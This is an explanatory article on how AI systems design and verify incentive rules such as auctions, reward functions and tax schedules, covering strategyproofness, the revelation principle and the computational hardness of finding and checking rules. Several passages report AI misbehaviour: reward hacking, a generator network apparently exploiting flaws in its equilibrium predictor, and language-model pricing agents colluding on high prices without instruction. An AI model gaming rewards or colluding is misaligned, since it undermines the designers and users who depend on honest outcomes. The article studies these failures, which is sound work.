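# Verifying AI systems that design incentives for other learning agents

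## What an AI system that designs incentives has to guarantee

An incentive rule maps what agents report or do to the payoffs they receive. Examples include auctions, tax schedules, bonus schemes and the reward functions that train robots. Economists call the study of choosing such rules mechanism design. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described markets and other institutions as systems in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. For decades people derived the rules by hand. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer finds a rule for each specific problem. Researchers have since used neural networks to search for rules, as well as language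 models that write them as program code.

An incentive rule is hard to trust because the agents adapt to it after the designer, who may be a person or an AI system, has chosen it. The designer's success depends on what the agents do after adapting. A rule that looks excellent for the behaviour the designer expected can therefore be worthless if it leads the agents to behave differently.

### Three cases

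Auctions are the best-studied case. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained a neural network called RegretNet to act as the auction. It takes in the bids and outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item and the payment each bidder owes. Training raises the seller's average revenue on simulated bidders and penalises any profit that a bidder could make by misstating what the items are worth to it. Theory offers little help beyond the simplest sales. Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximising way to sell one item in 1981, but when Dütting and colleagues wrote, decades of further work had not fully solved even the case of two bidders and two items. RegretNet's revenue figure assumes honest bids, so it is wrong if a bidder finds a profitable lie that the training missed.

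For a team of robots, the rule is a reward function, the score that a learning algorithm tries to raise. In *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes this function in Python. In one task, two four-legged robots must pass through a narrow gate without colliding. The language model splits the task into stages and writes a reward for each, and the robots train on these rewards in simulation. A second model that can read images judges the result and, if the robots fail, advises on how to rewrite the reward. The trained policy succeeded in 65% of 20 runs on real robots. Another task, in which two robot arms lift a pot, shows that robots can adapt to a reward without doing what was intended. Under one draft, the arms never raised the pot to the required 5 centimetres, because the term for keeping it level outweighed the term for lifting it. The arms lifted the pot after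 a rewrite that raised the lifting weight from 80 to 200, cut the balance weight from 2 to 1 and stopped squaring the height.

More recent work considers prices for software agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise, and want the rules of those markets designed before the markets form by accident. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) models a small market in which a seller's agent sets the price and a buyer's agent accepts or refuses. Each agent has its own estimate of what the good is worth to the buyer, so they can fail to trade even when they apply the same fairness rule. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposes a tax schedule for a whole population of simulated workers and revises it only after they have adapted to it for a "tax year".

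### The two-level problem

These cases share a form. Write r for the rule, b for the joint behaviour of the agents, and V(r, b) for what the designer gets when the agents behave as b under r. Let E(r) be the set of behaviours into which the agents may settle once r is in force. The designer's problem is then:

choose r to maximise V(r, b), where b ∈ E(r).

The upper level is the choice of r, and the lower level is the agents' own problem, whose solutions make up E(r). *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses this form for games in which each player picks one of finitely many actions. A single trained network outputs a rule for every game in a family. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) uses the form for agents that plan over time. The designer adds side payments to the agents' existing rewards and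 subtracts the cost of those payments from its gain.

E(r) often contains several behaviours, and the designer does not get to pick among them. An optimist scores r by the best b in E(r), a pessimist by the worst:

optimistic: maximise over r the largest V(r, b) with b ∈ E(r);

pessimistic: maximise over r the smallest V(r, b) with b ∈ E(r).

Wei and colleagues solve the optimistic version, which game theorists call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and note that it suits agents willing to break ties in the designer's favour. A search that minimises payments will produce such ties. Suppose an agent earns 1 more from action B than from action A, and the designer wants A. A payment of 1 for choosing A leaves the agent indifferent. The optimistic version counts that as enough, so the search stops at 1, even though the agent can still choose B at no loss. A pessimistic designer, who assumes the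 agent may choose B in a tie, pays slightly more than 1.

Thoma and colleagues instead deal with the ambiguity by computing the most random equilibrium in the set (the one of maximum entropy). They choose it because it is unique and changes smoothly with the rule, which lets them train by gradient descent. They argue that a central designer can help the agents coordinate. Without that coordination, the agents may play another equilibrium in E(r), and the score used in training may not apply.

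### Types, equilibria and the gain from deviating

An agent's *type* is its private information, such as how much it values an item. An *equilibrium* is a combination of behaviours in which no agent gains by deviating alone. A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting its type, whatever the others report. Much of the literature calls such a rule "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". The *deviation gain* is the most an agent can add to its payoff by departing from its intended behaviour while the others follow theirs.

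A bidder values an item at 0.8 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller wants the bidder to bid its true value. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so truthful bidding earns nothing, because the bidder either loses or pays 0.8 for something worth 0.8. A lower bid of b wins with probability b and yields a winning profit of 0.8 − b, so its average profit is b(0.8 − b). This is highest at b = 0.4, which gives a deviation gain of 0.16.

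In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other bid. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 and bids 0.8 now wins whenever the rival's bid x is below 0.8, and keeps 0.8 − x, for an average profit of 0.32. Bidding higher would only add wins at prices above 0.8, which lose money, and bidding lower would only give up profitable wins. No other bid does better against any x, so the deviation gain is 0. The same argument works for every value, so the rule is strategyproof. The bid decides whether the bidder wins but doesn't affect the price it pays, and Garrido-Merchán, in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), sees this as the designer's central device.

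Auction papers use *regret* to mean the deviation gain, but in the study of learning it means the gap between what a learner has earned over many rounds and what the best single fixed action would have earned in the same rounds. A no-regret learner is one whose average gap per round shrinks to zero. If the bidder above truthfully bids 0.8 in every round of the first-price auction, it earns about 0.16 less per round than the best fixed bid would. A no-regret learner in its place will stop bidding truthfully, and its average regret will shrink to zero. The auction's regret will still be about 0.16, because it is measured at truthful bids.

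### The revelation principle

A search confined to rules that reward honesty excludes many useful rules, such as the first-price auction, but it can still include rules that produce the same outcomes. For example, when two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidding half its value is an equilibrium of the first-price auction. A seller could instead ask both bidders for their values and enter half of each as the bid. A bidder who wants to bid 0.4 would then report its true value of 0.8, and the outcome would be the same.

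The revelation principle extends this trick to any rule with an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, an agent of type t sends some message m(t). The corresponding *direct* rule asks each agent for its type and treats the answer t′ as the old rule treated the message m(t′). If an agent of type t could profit from answering t′, it could have profited from sending m(t′) under the old rule, so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the direct rule, with the same outcome as before.

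This makes the search much easier, because the designer can consider only direct rules and replace the lower level of the problem with a constraint that no agent can gain by lying. RegretNet does this. It trains on sampled true values, entered as bids, and never computes an equilibrium. The principle also shows where searching is pointless. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, with both values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule with voluntary participation makes them trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. In a double auction, both name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. One equilibrium of this auction produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. By the same theorem, no rule of any kind achieves larger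 expected gains than this equilibrium.

The proof fixes one equilibrium, and its conclusion applies only to that one, so a designer who has checked that honesty is an equilibrium has learned about only one member of E(r). There may be others. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the double auction has uncountably many equilibria, with gains from trade ranging from the best attainable down to zero.

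### Reward functions: actions in place of reports

A robot in training does not declare a type; it acts and receives reward for its actions. Garrido-Merchán argues that training one agent nevertheless matches mechanism design exactly: the reward function is the designer's commitment, the agent's optimal policy is its best response, and choosing a reward that makes the wanted policy optimal is a mechanism design problem with a single participant. With several agents, the result is an equilibrium instead of an optimum. Under this correspondence, reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in ways the designer did not want, is a failure of incentive compatibility. The deviation gain becomes the return of the agent's best policy under the reward as written, minus the return of the intended policy, with the other agents' policies held fixed.

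The revelation principle still applies, because the general form that Myerson developed between 1979 and 1986 covers agents whose actions the designer cannot observe. In this form, the rule recommends an action to each agent, and it must give each agent an incentive to follow the recommendation as well as to report honestly.

Agents on one team can still face conflicting incentives. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, study Overcooked, a cooking game used to test coordination. In one layout, a counter separates two chefs, and one must pass ingredients to the other. Delivering the right soup earns a reward of 20. The game's built-in bonuses add 3 for putting an ingredient into the pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is useful and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, each credited to the chef who acts. The chef who passes the ingredients gets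 no bonus for doing so, although the soup can't be made without them, while the chef who picks up a soup gets the 5 even if no one ordered it. The chefs did not learn to cooperate under these bonuses, but they did when Urgun and Gungor split the same bonuses equally between them, leaving the team's total unchanged.

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus equal to the discounted change in some function of the state, which guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same. Urgun and Gungor point out that most bonuses used in practice do not have this form.

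### What a guarantee can mean

"Agents have no incentive to deviate" can express very different claims about a rule, depending on several choices.

One choice is which behaviours the guarantee covers. The weakest guarantee is that some equilibrium gives the wanted outcome. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to do so, and Eric Maskin showed in 1977 when this is possible. Strategyproofness alone is not enough for full implementation. For example, suppose two bidders in a second-price auction each value the item at no more than 1, and one always bids 1 while the other always bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 1, so neither gains by deviating alone. In this equilibrium, the seller earns nothing and the item may go to the bidder who values it less.

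Agents that learn may not settle into such an equilibrium. The joint play of no-regret learners approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. A guarantee that holds for every course of learning has to cover at least that set, and some guarantees do. In smooth games, a bound proved for ordinary equilibria on how much selfish behaviour worsens the outcome also holds for the average over any run of no-regret learners. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of road traffic, where if delay on each link grows linearly with load, the total delay with selfish drivers is at most 4/3 of the minimum a planner could achieve.

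A guarantee of honesty can hold in every case or only on average. Strategyproofness requires that honesty be best for each type an agent may have and each set of reports by the others. A Bayesian guarantee requires only that honesty be best on average over the types the others may have, so more rules satisfy it. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found strategyproof rules that build a public project exactly when people's combined willingness to pay exceeds its cost, but the taxes these rules raise do not in general add up to that cost. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget with a Bayesian rule, but some people would rather not take part in it. Without payments, strategyproofness is nearly impossible to achieve. Allan Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that when there are at least three alternatives to choose from, the only strategyproof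 voting rules are dictatorships.

Dütting and colleagues also use an average in their measure, the *expected ex post regret*. For each combination of values, they calculate the most a bidder could have gained by lying had it known the other bids, and then they average those gains. For the bidder with value 0.8 in the first-price auction, this gives 0.32 instead of 0.16, because a bidder that knows the rival's bid can bid just above it. The table shows how much a bidder gains by deviating from truthful bidding in that auction, against the same evenly spread rival bid, under nine readings.

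| Bidder's value | One bid, fixed in advance | Best reply to each rival bid, averaged | Best reply to the worst-case rival bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Average over values from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Worst case (value 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The largest entry is twelve times the smallest, for one and the same rule. In the second-price auction all nine entries are 0.

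If every combination of values can occur, an average ex post gain of zero means that the worst-case gain is also zero. As Dütting and colleagues note, the gain is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the rule is strategyproof. Learned rules rarely reach zero, so the designer also has to choose how much gain to tolerate. Game theorists speak of an ε-equilibrium when no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) set the maximum tolerated regret for its version of RegretNet at 0.0001. An average regret of 0.0001 could still mean that a type occurring once in 10,000 draws gains 1 by lying. A small ε also limits only the agent's gain, not the designer's loss. In the payment example, the indifferent agent gains nothing by choosing B, but the designer loses everything it paid for.

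All these definitions consider only one agent deviating at a time. Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 meets a rival with value 0.6 in the second-price auction. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 0.6. If the rival agrees to bid 0, the price drops to 0 and the two have 0.6 to share. A strategyproof rule can therefore be vulnerable to a coalition, and learning agents may form one without any agreement. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), language models acting as pricing agents have arrived at prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, as simpler learning algorithms did before them. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that AI systems might make commitments that people cannot by showing one another some of their code, and that their collusion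 may be harder to detect.

A deviation gain is also a maximum over some list of actions, so it does not bound what an agent could gain from an action missing from the list. AISI asks how well safety mechanisms hold up when an AI agent has capabilities nobody anticipated. The nearest result in economics is Gabriel Carroll's 2015 proof that a principal who does not know what actions an agent can take gets the best worst-case outcome from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the principal, for example through sabotage. AISI does not want to assume that of AI agents, and lists finding the best rule without it as an open problem.

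Most of these guarantees assume that agents pursue the payoffs a rule gives them and know their own types. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that language models meet the first condition unevenly. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never bid its exact value in a task where the theory called for it, although the outcomes could look just as efficient from outside. An operator who swaps the model behind a negotiating agent could therefore change the incentives in every negotiation without any visible sign. The second condition failed in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where copies of Claude traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with each. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its employee's on 61% of pairs, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Strategyproofness removes an agent's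 reason to misreport what it believes its owner wants, but it does not correct a mistaken belief.

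## How hard it is to find a good rule and to check one

By the revelation principle, a designer can limit the search to direct rules under which each agent does best by being honest. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) studied how much computation that search takes. Their version of the problem has a finite list of outcomes and a finite list of types for each agent. A prior gives the probability of each type, and a utility function gives each agent's payoff from every outcome, depending on its type. The designer's objective scores each outcome given the agents' true types, and could be the sum of the agents' utilities or the designer's own profit.

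A deterministic rule is then a table with one outcome for every combination of reports. The designer wants to know whether some table makes honesty best for every agent and reaches an average score of at least G. If the rule cannot use payments, this problem is NP-complete, even with two agents and with the sum of their utilities as the objective. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

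### Why the best deterministic rule is hard to find

Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by reducing a known hard problem to a design problem. The hard problem starts with n points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to find K points of which no two are joined. In the design problem, each of two agents has one type per point, all equally likely. If both report the same point, the rule picks either a high outcome, worth 2 to each, or a low one, worth 1 to each. If they report two points joined by a line, the rule has to favour one agent, who gets 5n², while the other gets 1. If they report two different points with no line between them, both get 2. Penalties of 5n² deter every lie except copying the other agent's report at a point where the rule picks the high outcome.

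A truthful rule never picks the high outcome at two points joined by a line. If it did, then when the agents' types were those two points, one agent would get only 1 and could get 2 by copying the other. Conitzer and Sandholm set G so that a truthful rule reaches it only by picking the high outcome at K or more points. Conversely, any K unjoined points give a truthful rule that reaches G, because on each line the rule can favour the agent who would otherwise be tempted to copy. A fast way to find out whether such a rule exists would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether K unjoined points exist.

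A second proof, based on the knapsack problem, covers the Bayesian guarantee. Conitzer's *Automated Mechanism Design* (2006), a chapter of a doctoral thesis, shows that the design problem stays NP-complete with a single reporting agent if the objective also counts the utility of someone whose preferences are already known. The problem is therefore hard even when agents don't have to guess about one another, because each entry in the table affects what every other type could get by lying, so the designer can't fill in the entries one at a time.

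### Lotteries turn the search into a linear program

The problem becomes easy if the rule may answer a report with a lottery over outcomes. For two agents, let s be the first agent's type and t the second's, with prior probabilities P₁(s) and P₂(t), utilities u₁ and u₂, and objective g. The unknowns are the probabilities p(o | s, t) with which the rule picks outcome o after reports s and t. The designer's problem is:

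maximise Σ P₁(s) P₂(t) p(o | s, t) g(s, t, o), summed over all s, t and o, subject to

p(o | s, t) ≥ 0 and Σₒ p(o | s, t) = 1, for all s and t;

Σₒ p(o | s, t) u₁(s, o) ≥ Σₒ p(o | s′, t) u₁(s, o), for all s, s′ and t;

Σₒ p(o | s, t) u₂(t, o) ≥ Σₒ p(o | s, t′) u₂(t, o), for all s, t and t′.

The last two lines require that neither agent gain by reporting s′ instead of s, or t′ instead of t, whatever the other reports. The unknowns are multiplied only by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For the Bayesian guarantee, the designer averages both sides of each truthfulness inequality over the other agent's types. With 10 types per agent, that cuts the number of these inequalities from 1,800 to 180. The method works for any fixed number of agents. A deterministic rule also requires every p to be 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into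 an integer program and makes the problem hard again.

A small example shows what lotteries can add. One agent has two equally likely types, and there are three outcomes, a, b and c. Type 1 values them at 1, 2 and 0, and type 2 at 0, 2 and 1. The designer earns 1 for giving a to type 1 or b to type 2, and 0 otherwise. The designer would like to do both, but then type 1 would claim to be type 2 to get b, which it values at 2, instead of a, which it values at 1. None of the other eight deterministic rules earns more than 0.5 on average. Always choosing a is truthful and earns 0.5, so that is the best a deterministic rule can do.

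Now suppose the designer gives type 1 outcome a and gives type 2 an even lottery over b and c. If type 1 lied, it would get 2 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 1, which is no more than it gets by being honest. Type 2 gets 1.5 by being honest and 0 by lying. The designer earns 1 from type 1 and an average of 0.5 from type 2, so its overall average is 0.75.

No lottery does better than an average of 0.75. Let x and y be the probabilities that type 1 gets a and b, and let z be the probability that type 2 gets b. Type 1 is honest only if x + 2y ≥ 2z, so z is at most x/2 + y. The designer's average earnings, (x + z)/2, are then at most (1.5x + y)/2. Since x + y cannot exceed 1, this is at most 0.75. A linear-programming solver can supply this kind of argument, called a dual solution, with every optimum it finds, and anyone can check the argument by arithmetic.

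Like the minimal payment in the earlier example, this optimum leaves the agent indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If type 1 lies, the designer's 0.75 drops to 0.25, which is worse than under the deterministic rule. Lowering type 2's chance of b from 0.50 to 0.49 breaks the tie and reduces the designer's 0.75 by only 0.005.

In an example from Conitzer's thesis chapter, an arbitrator decides who gets a painting in a divorce. Each spouse cares strongly about it with probability 0.2. The arbitrator can give it to either of them, leave it in joint ownership in a museum or burn it. A spouse who cares strongly values getting the painting at 100, one who doesn't values it at 2, and both value burning it at −10. The best deterministic strategyproof rule ignores the reports and always gives the painting to the same spouse, for an average total utility of 21.6. The best deterministic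 rule with only a Bayesian guarantee burns it when both claim to care strongly, which discourages exaggeration and raises the average to about 32.5. If the rule can use lotteries, it burns the painting in only 45% of those cases, and the average rises to about 35.1. Each rule is optimal for the objective as written, but an arbitrator might not accept burning a painting. The burning is easy to notice here because the rule's table has only four entries, one for each pair of reports.

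### Checking a table and checking a program

With three agents and 10 types each, a deterministic rule is a table of 1,000 entries. To check that it is strategyproof, a computer goes through each agent (3), each true type (10), each false report (9) and each combination of reports by the other two (100). That makes 27,000 inequalities, each a comparison of two numbers, and a laptop can check them all in well under a second. But with five possible outcomes, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, a number with 699 digits. This contrast between checking a rule and finding one is typical of NP-complete problems. Even if an untrusted system took months to find the table, the designer could verify that the rule is truthful and calculate its average score without knowing how the system found it. The check does not cover other equilibria, which can be much harder to rule out.

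This advantage depends on having the table. Suppose two bidders compete for 10 items and each puts one of 10 values on each item. Each bidder then has 10¹⁰ possible types, and the table would need 10²⁰ entries. A neural network such as RegretNet, or a rule written as program code, computes an entry only when given the bidders' reports, so the full table is never written out. Checking every entry against every lie would take about 2 × 10³⁰ comparisons.

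Unless P equals NP, no fast check works for every program, though a cleverer check may exist for a particular one. Suppose an agent's type is a string of 100 bits, and the agent values a prize at 1 whatever its type. The program awards the prize if the reported string satisfies a certain logical formula, and the designer knows one string that does not. If any other string satisfies the formula, an agent whose type is the known string gains by reporting the other one. The rule is therefore truthful only if no string satisfies the formula, and deciding that is as hard as any NP-complete problem. If only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings satisfies it, random testing will almost certainly miss that string.

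If the rule is a program, the designer can easily verify that a given lie is profitable by running the program on the true report and the false one and comparing the payoffs. In general, there is no comparably short proof that no profitable lie exists, though integer programming can determine whether one does for some small neural auctions.

Allowing lotteries doesn't make the search easy when there are very many types, because the linear program has a variable for every combination of types and outcomes. Even with one buyer, m items give 2ᵐ types if the buyer's values for them are independent and each is one of two amounts. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method finds the revenue-maximising rule in this case, whether the rule is direct or indirect, truthful or not.

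### Correlated bidders

Myerson's solution for selling one item assumes that the bidders' values are independent, but they are often correlated, for instance when two firms bid for the same oil field on the basis of similar surveys. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Papadimitriou and Pierrakos, 2010) is about finding the deterministic strategyproof auction with the highest revenue, given a list of every combination of values and its probability. For two bidders, the paper gives a method whose running time grows with the cube of the length of the list. For three bidders, it proves that even finding an auction that comes within 0.05% of the best revenue is NP-hard.

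Their proof represents the auction geometrically. In such an auction, each bidder faces a price set by the other bids and wins by bidding at least that price. Each combination of the three bidders' values is a point in a cubic grid, and a decision such as "bidder 1 wins from 7 upwards when the others bid 3 and 5" is a row of points parallel to one axis. Each row has an expected revenue. Rows that belong to different bidders must not cross, because the item would then go to two bidders at once. The best auction is the set of non-crossing rows with the highest total expected revenue.

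With two bidders, the grid is two-dimensional, and every crossing involves a row for bidder 1 and a row for bidder 2. Standard network-flow algorithms can handle these two-sided conflicts. With three bidders, the grid can encode a logic puzzle. Some rows represent a variable being true or false, others represent conditions on the variables, and the highest possible revenue depends on how many of the conditions can be true at once.

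A seller would hardly notice a loss of 0.05%, and the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always earns 99% of the optimum. The best guarantee known at the time was much weaker. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) shows that a linear program finds the best auction with lotteries in time polynomial in the length of the list. But with 40 bidders who each have two possible values, the list can contain about a trillion combinations. The paper's alternative excludes all but the two highest bidders, uses the excluded bids to update the odds on the remaining two values, and then runs the best two-bidder auction. This auction is deterministic and strategyproof, and it earns at least 3/5 of what the best auction with lotteries would earn, whatever the distribution. A seller who uses it therefore knows in advance, without finding the optimum,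 that it will miss at most 2/5 of that revenue.

### An equilibrium solver inside the search

The linear program doesn't have to compute an equilibrium, because it makes honesty an equilibrium. When agents have no private information and simply choose actions, that shortcut isn't available, and the designer must work out how the agents will play under each candidate rule. Thoma and colleagues include this calculation in the search for a rule. One neural network, the generator, takes a description of the situation and outputs payments or taxes, which define a game. A second network, trained beforehand and then kept fixed, predicts the equilibrium of that game. Both networks are differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a change in the generator would affect the designer's score at the predicted equilibrium, and adjust the generator accordingly.

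The experiments cover two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player. In one task, an employer pays workers according to an outcome, without seeing who did what. Thoma and colleagues give the example of a father who must reward his two children based only on whether the Christmas tree is standing, missing or burnt down. In another task, taxes steer users between machines so that the last job finishes sooner. Thoma and colleagues tested both tasks with correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by departing from a recommended action after seeing it, and with the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. They scored the finished rules with the equilibrium network and then with an exact solver. They also ran a simple local search from the generator's answer to see how much improvement the generator had missed. The table gives average improvements over no intervention.

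| Task and equilibrium | Scored by the network | Scored by the exact solver | Exact solver, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Scheduling, correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 | 0.352 |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 | 0.077 |

The network overstated the improvement in every row, by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 5. In the contract task with correlated equilibria, it rated 79% of the contracts as harmless to the employer, but the exact solver's results showed that 52% were. In almost half of those test games, the employer would have been better off offering nothing. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator may be exploiting errors in the equilibrium network, and suggest continuing to train that network on the games the generator produces.

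A third task was to construct a game with a given target equilibrium. The average distance from the target was 0.056 when measured with the network and 0.175 when measured with the exact solver, compared with 0.400 for a baseline in which all combinations of actions are equally likely. The method therefore still finds useful rules, although they are worse than they appear from its own scores.

Even the exact scores apply to only one equilibrium, the most random one, in which an agent may still gain up to 0.01 by deviating. Thoma and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is never the one most favourable to the employer, which makes the score less fragile if the agents play another. It is not the least favourable one either, so the score is not a lower bound. The method also gives no bound on how far a rule falls short of the best possible rule. The computation it needs grows in proportion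 to the number of joint actions, and ten players with 16 actions each have about a trillion joint actions.

### When the optimizer finds nothing better

Solving a linear program to completion proves that none of the rules it covers is better than the one found, and the dual solution lets others check the proof. Solving an integer program to completion also proves this, and one that stops early still gives an upper bound. In the example with outcomes a, b and c, a designer who wants a deterministic rule but has solved only the linear program knows that no rule can earn more than 0.75. A deterministic rule that earns 0.5 is therefore within 0.25 of the best deterministic rule, and in this example it is the best. All these proofs assume that the lists and the prior are right, so they don't cover an agent whose type is missing from the list.

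Neither gradient descent nor a language model that proposes one rule after another gives such a bound. When such a method finds no improvement, how strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how thorough the search was and how well the method does on problems with known answers. In the contract task with correlated equilibria, a local search of 400 trial evaluations per game raised the average exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29. The generator's failure to improve further had therefore been weak evidence that little improvement remained.

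How hard it is to find the best rule can depend on the requirements the rule must meet. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asked for a fast way to find the best deterministic strategyproof rule when payments must always sum to zero and nobody may lose by taking part. The answers to similar problems are known. If the rule may use lotteries, a linear program can find the best one. If payments need not sum to zero, Clarke and Groves's rules maximise total utility directly. If no payments are allowed, the problem is NP-hard. Conitzer had prepared the question for a research programme in 2015 and later posted it online, still unsolved.

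Before posting the problem, Conitzer tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on it. *More on AI and math* (2026) recounts that the model at first couldn't open the file and spent a long time on a wrong guess at what the problem was. It then made good partial progress, mostly by finding cases in which the linear program's bound is higher than what any deterministic rule achieves, but it did not solve the problem. Soon afterwards, according to Conitzer's follow-up, *Even more on AI and math* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell got a solution from the same model after suggesting that it try to prove the problem NP-hard. The first attempt had therefore shown little about whether the model could solve the problem.

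A search that finds nothing better may have been looking for a better rule or for a lie that would profit an agent. A designer who misses a better rule loses some revenue or welfare, but the guarantee on the chosen rule still holds. Missing a profitable lie makes the guarantee false, and the agents can keep looking for that lie for as long as the rule is in force.

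## Limiting the search to rules that are safe by construction

A designer doesn't have to test a rule for profitable lies if the search is limited to rules under which no agent can gain by lying. The optimizer still chooses prices, weights or bonuses, but only within a family of rules that a single proof covers. A bad search may return a rule that earns little, but agents still can't gain by lying under it. To check a rule, the designer only has to confirm that it belongs to the family, which is often clear from the structure of the program.

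Designers of auctions use menus and affine maximisers, designers of reward functions use potential-based shaping, and linear contracts suit agents whose abilities the designer does not fully know. But the best rule may lie outside the chosen family, and every proof rests on assumptions about the agents, assumptions that may not hold when the rule is in use.

### Menus

A seller with one buyer can offer a menu of options, each with a price and a probability of receiving each item. One option is always to get nothing and pay nothing. The buyer reports its values, and the rule picks the best option for a buyer with those values. An honest buyer therefore gets the option it would have picked itself, and lying can only get it another option from the same menu, which is no better. This holds for any options at any prices, so an optimizer can set them freely.

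Suppose the seller has two items, and the buyer's value for each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best menu charges 2/3 for either item and about 0.86 for both. A buyer with values of 0.8 and 0.3 gains 0.13 from buying the first item alone and 0.24 from buying both, so it gets both if it reports its values honestly. If it claimed not to want the second item, it would get only the first and gain only 0.13.

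RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, is a neural network that stores such a menu and picks the option that maximizes the buyer's expected value minus the price. A tiny price change can make the buyer switch options, causing a jump in revenue that gradient descent cannot follow. The network therefore uses a smooth blend of the options during training, and the finished auction uses the exact choice. On the two-item problem, RochetNet earned 0.550, which matches the known optimum, and RegretNet earned 0.554. No strategyproof rule can average more than the optimum, so the excess came from lies that RegretNet left slightly profitable, or from sampling error.

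With one buyer, restricting the search to menus does not, in principle, rule out any strategyproof auction with voluntary participation. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) recounts that Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 work implies every such auction is equivalent to some menu, though the menu may be infinitely long.

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the other bids but not on that bidder's own bid. In a second-price auction, for example, each bidder's menu is to take nothing or to buy the item at the highest rival bid. Every strategyproof auction can be written as a set of such menus, but most sets of menus are not auctions, because two bidders may choose the same item. Cutting both bidders' shares until they fit would break strategyproofness, because the first bidder's share would then depend on the second bidder's choice, which depends on a menu computed from the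 first bidder's bid. The first bidder could therefore gain by changing that bid.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves the problem by changing prices in advance. Its networks produce each bidder's menu using only the other bidders' bids, and training penalises menus that lead bidders to choose more of an item than is available. A few conflicts remain after training. To remove them, the method lays a grid over the bidders' possible values. At each grid point for the rivals' values, an integer program finds the smallest price changes that ensure that, whatever grid value the bidder has, it prefers some option compatible with the rivals' choices to every incompatible one. A solution always exists, because high enough prices make the bidder prefer to buy nothing.

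Real bids fall between grid points. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the networks' outputs can change as bids change, which lets them calculate how much an option's appeal can change within half a grid step. The compatible option has to win by at least that much, so the bidder's choice stays the same throughout the cell around each grid point. The price changes depend only on the rivals' bids, so a bidder cannot trigger or avoid them by lying.

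The published margin is too small for some auctions. The proof assumes that the value of a bundle changes by at most half a grid step within a cell, which is true for a bidder who wants only one item. But if a bidder's values for the items add up, its value for a bundle of five can change by five half-steps, and the bidder might then switch to an incompatible option. The margin is still large enough for two items. A wider margin would repair the proof for more items, but it would also make the price changes larger. With a guarantee by construction, the designer doesn't have to check each rule, but someone still has to check the proof and the code that implements it.

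The adjustment also takes a lot of computing. For two bidders and two items, with 10,000 grid points per bidder, it initially required Wang and colleagues to solve 10,000 integer programs averaging 9,771 seconds each, or about three years if run one after another. They skipped the grid points that had no conflict and removed most of the variables from the other programs, which left 3,527 programs of about 1.1 seconds each, or roughly an hour of computing. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. *BundleFlow* (2025) learns menus for a single bidder who may value bundles at more or less than the sum of their parts, and it identifies the computation this grid requires as the main obstacle to serving several such bidders.

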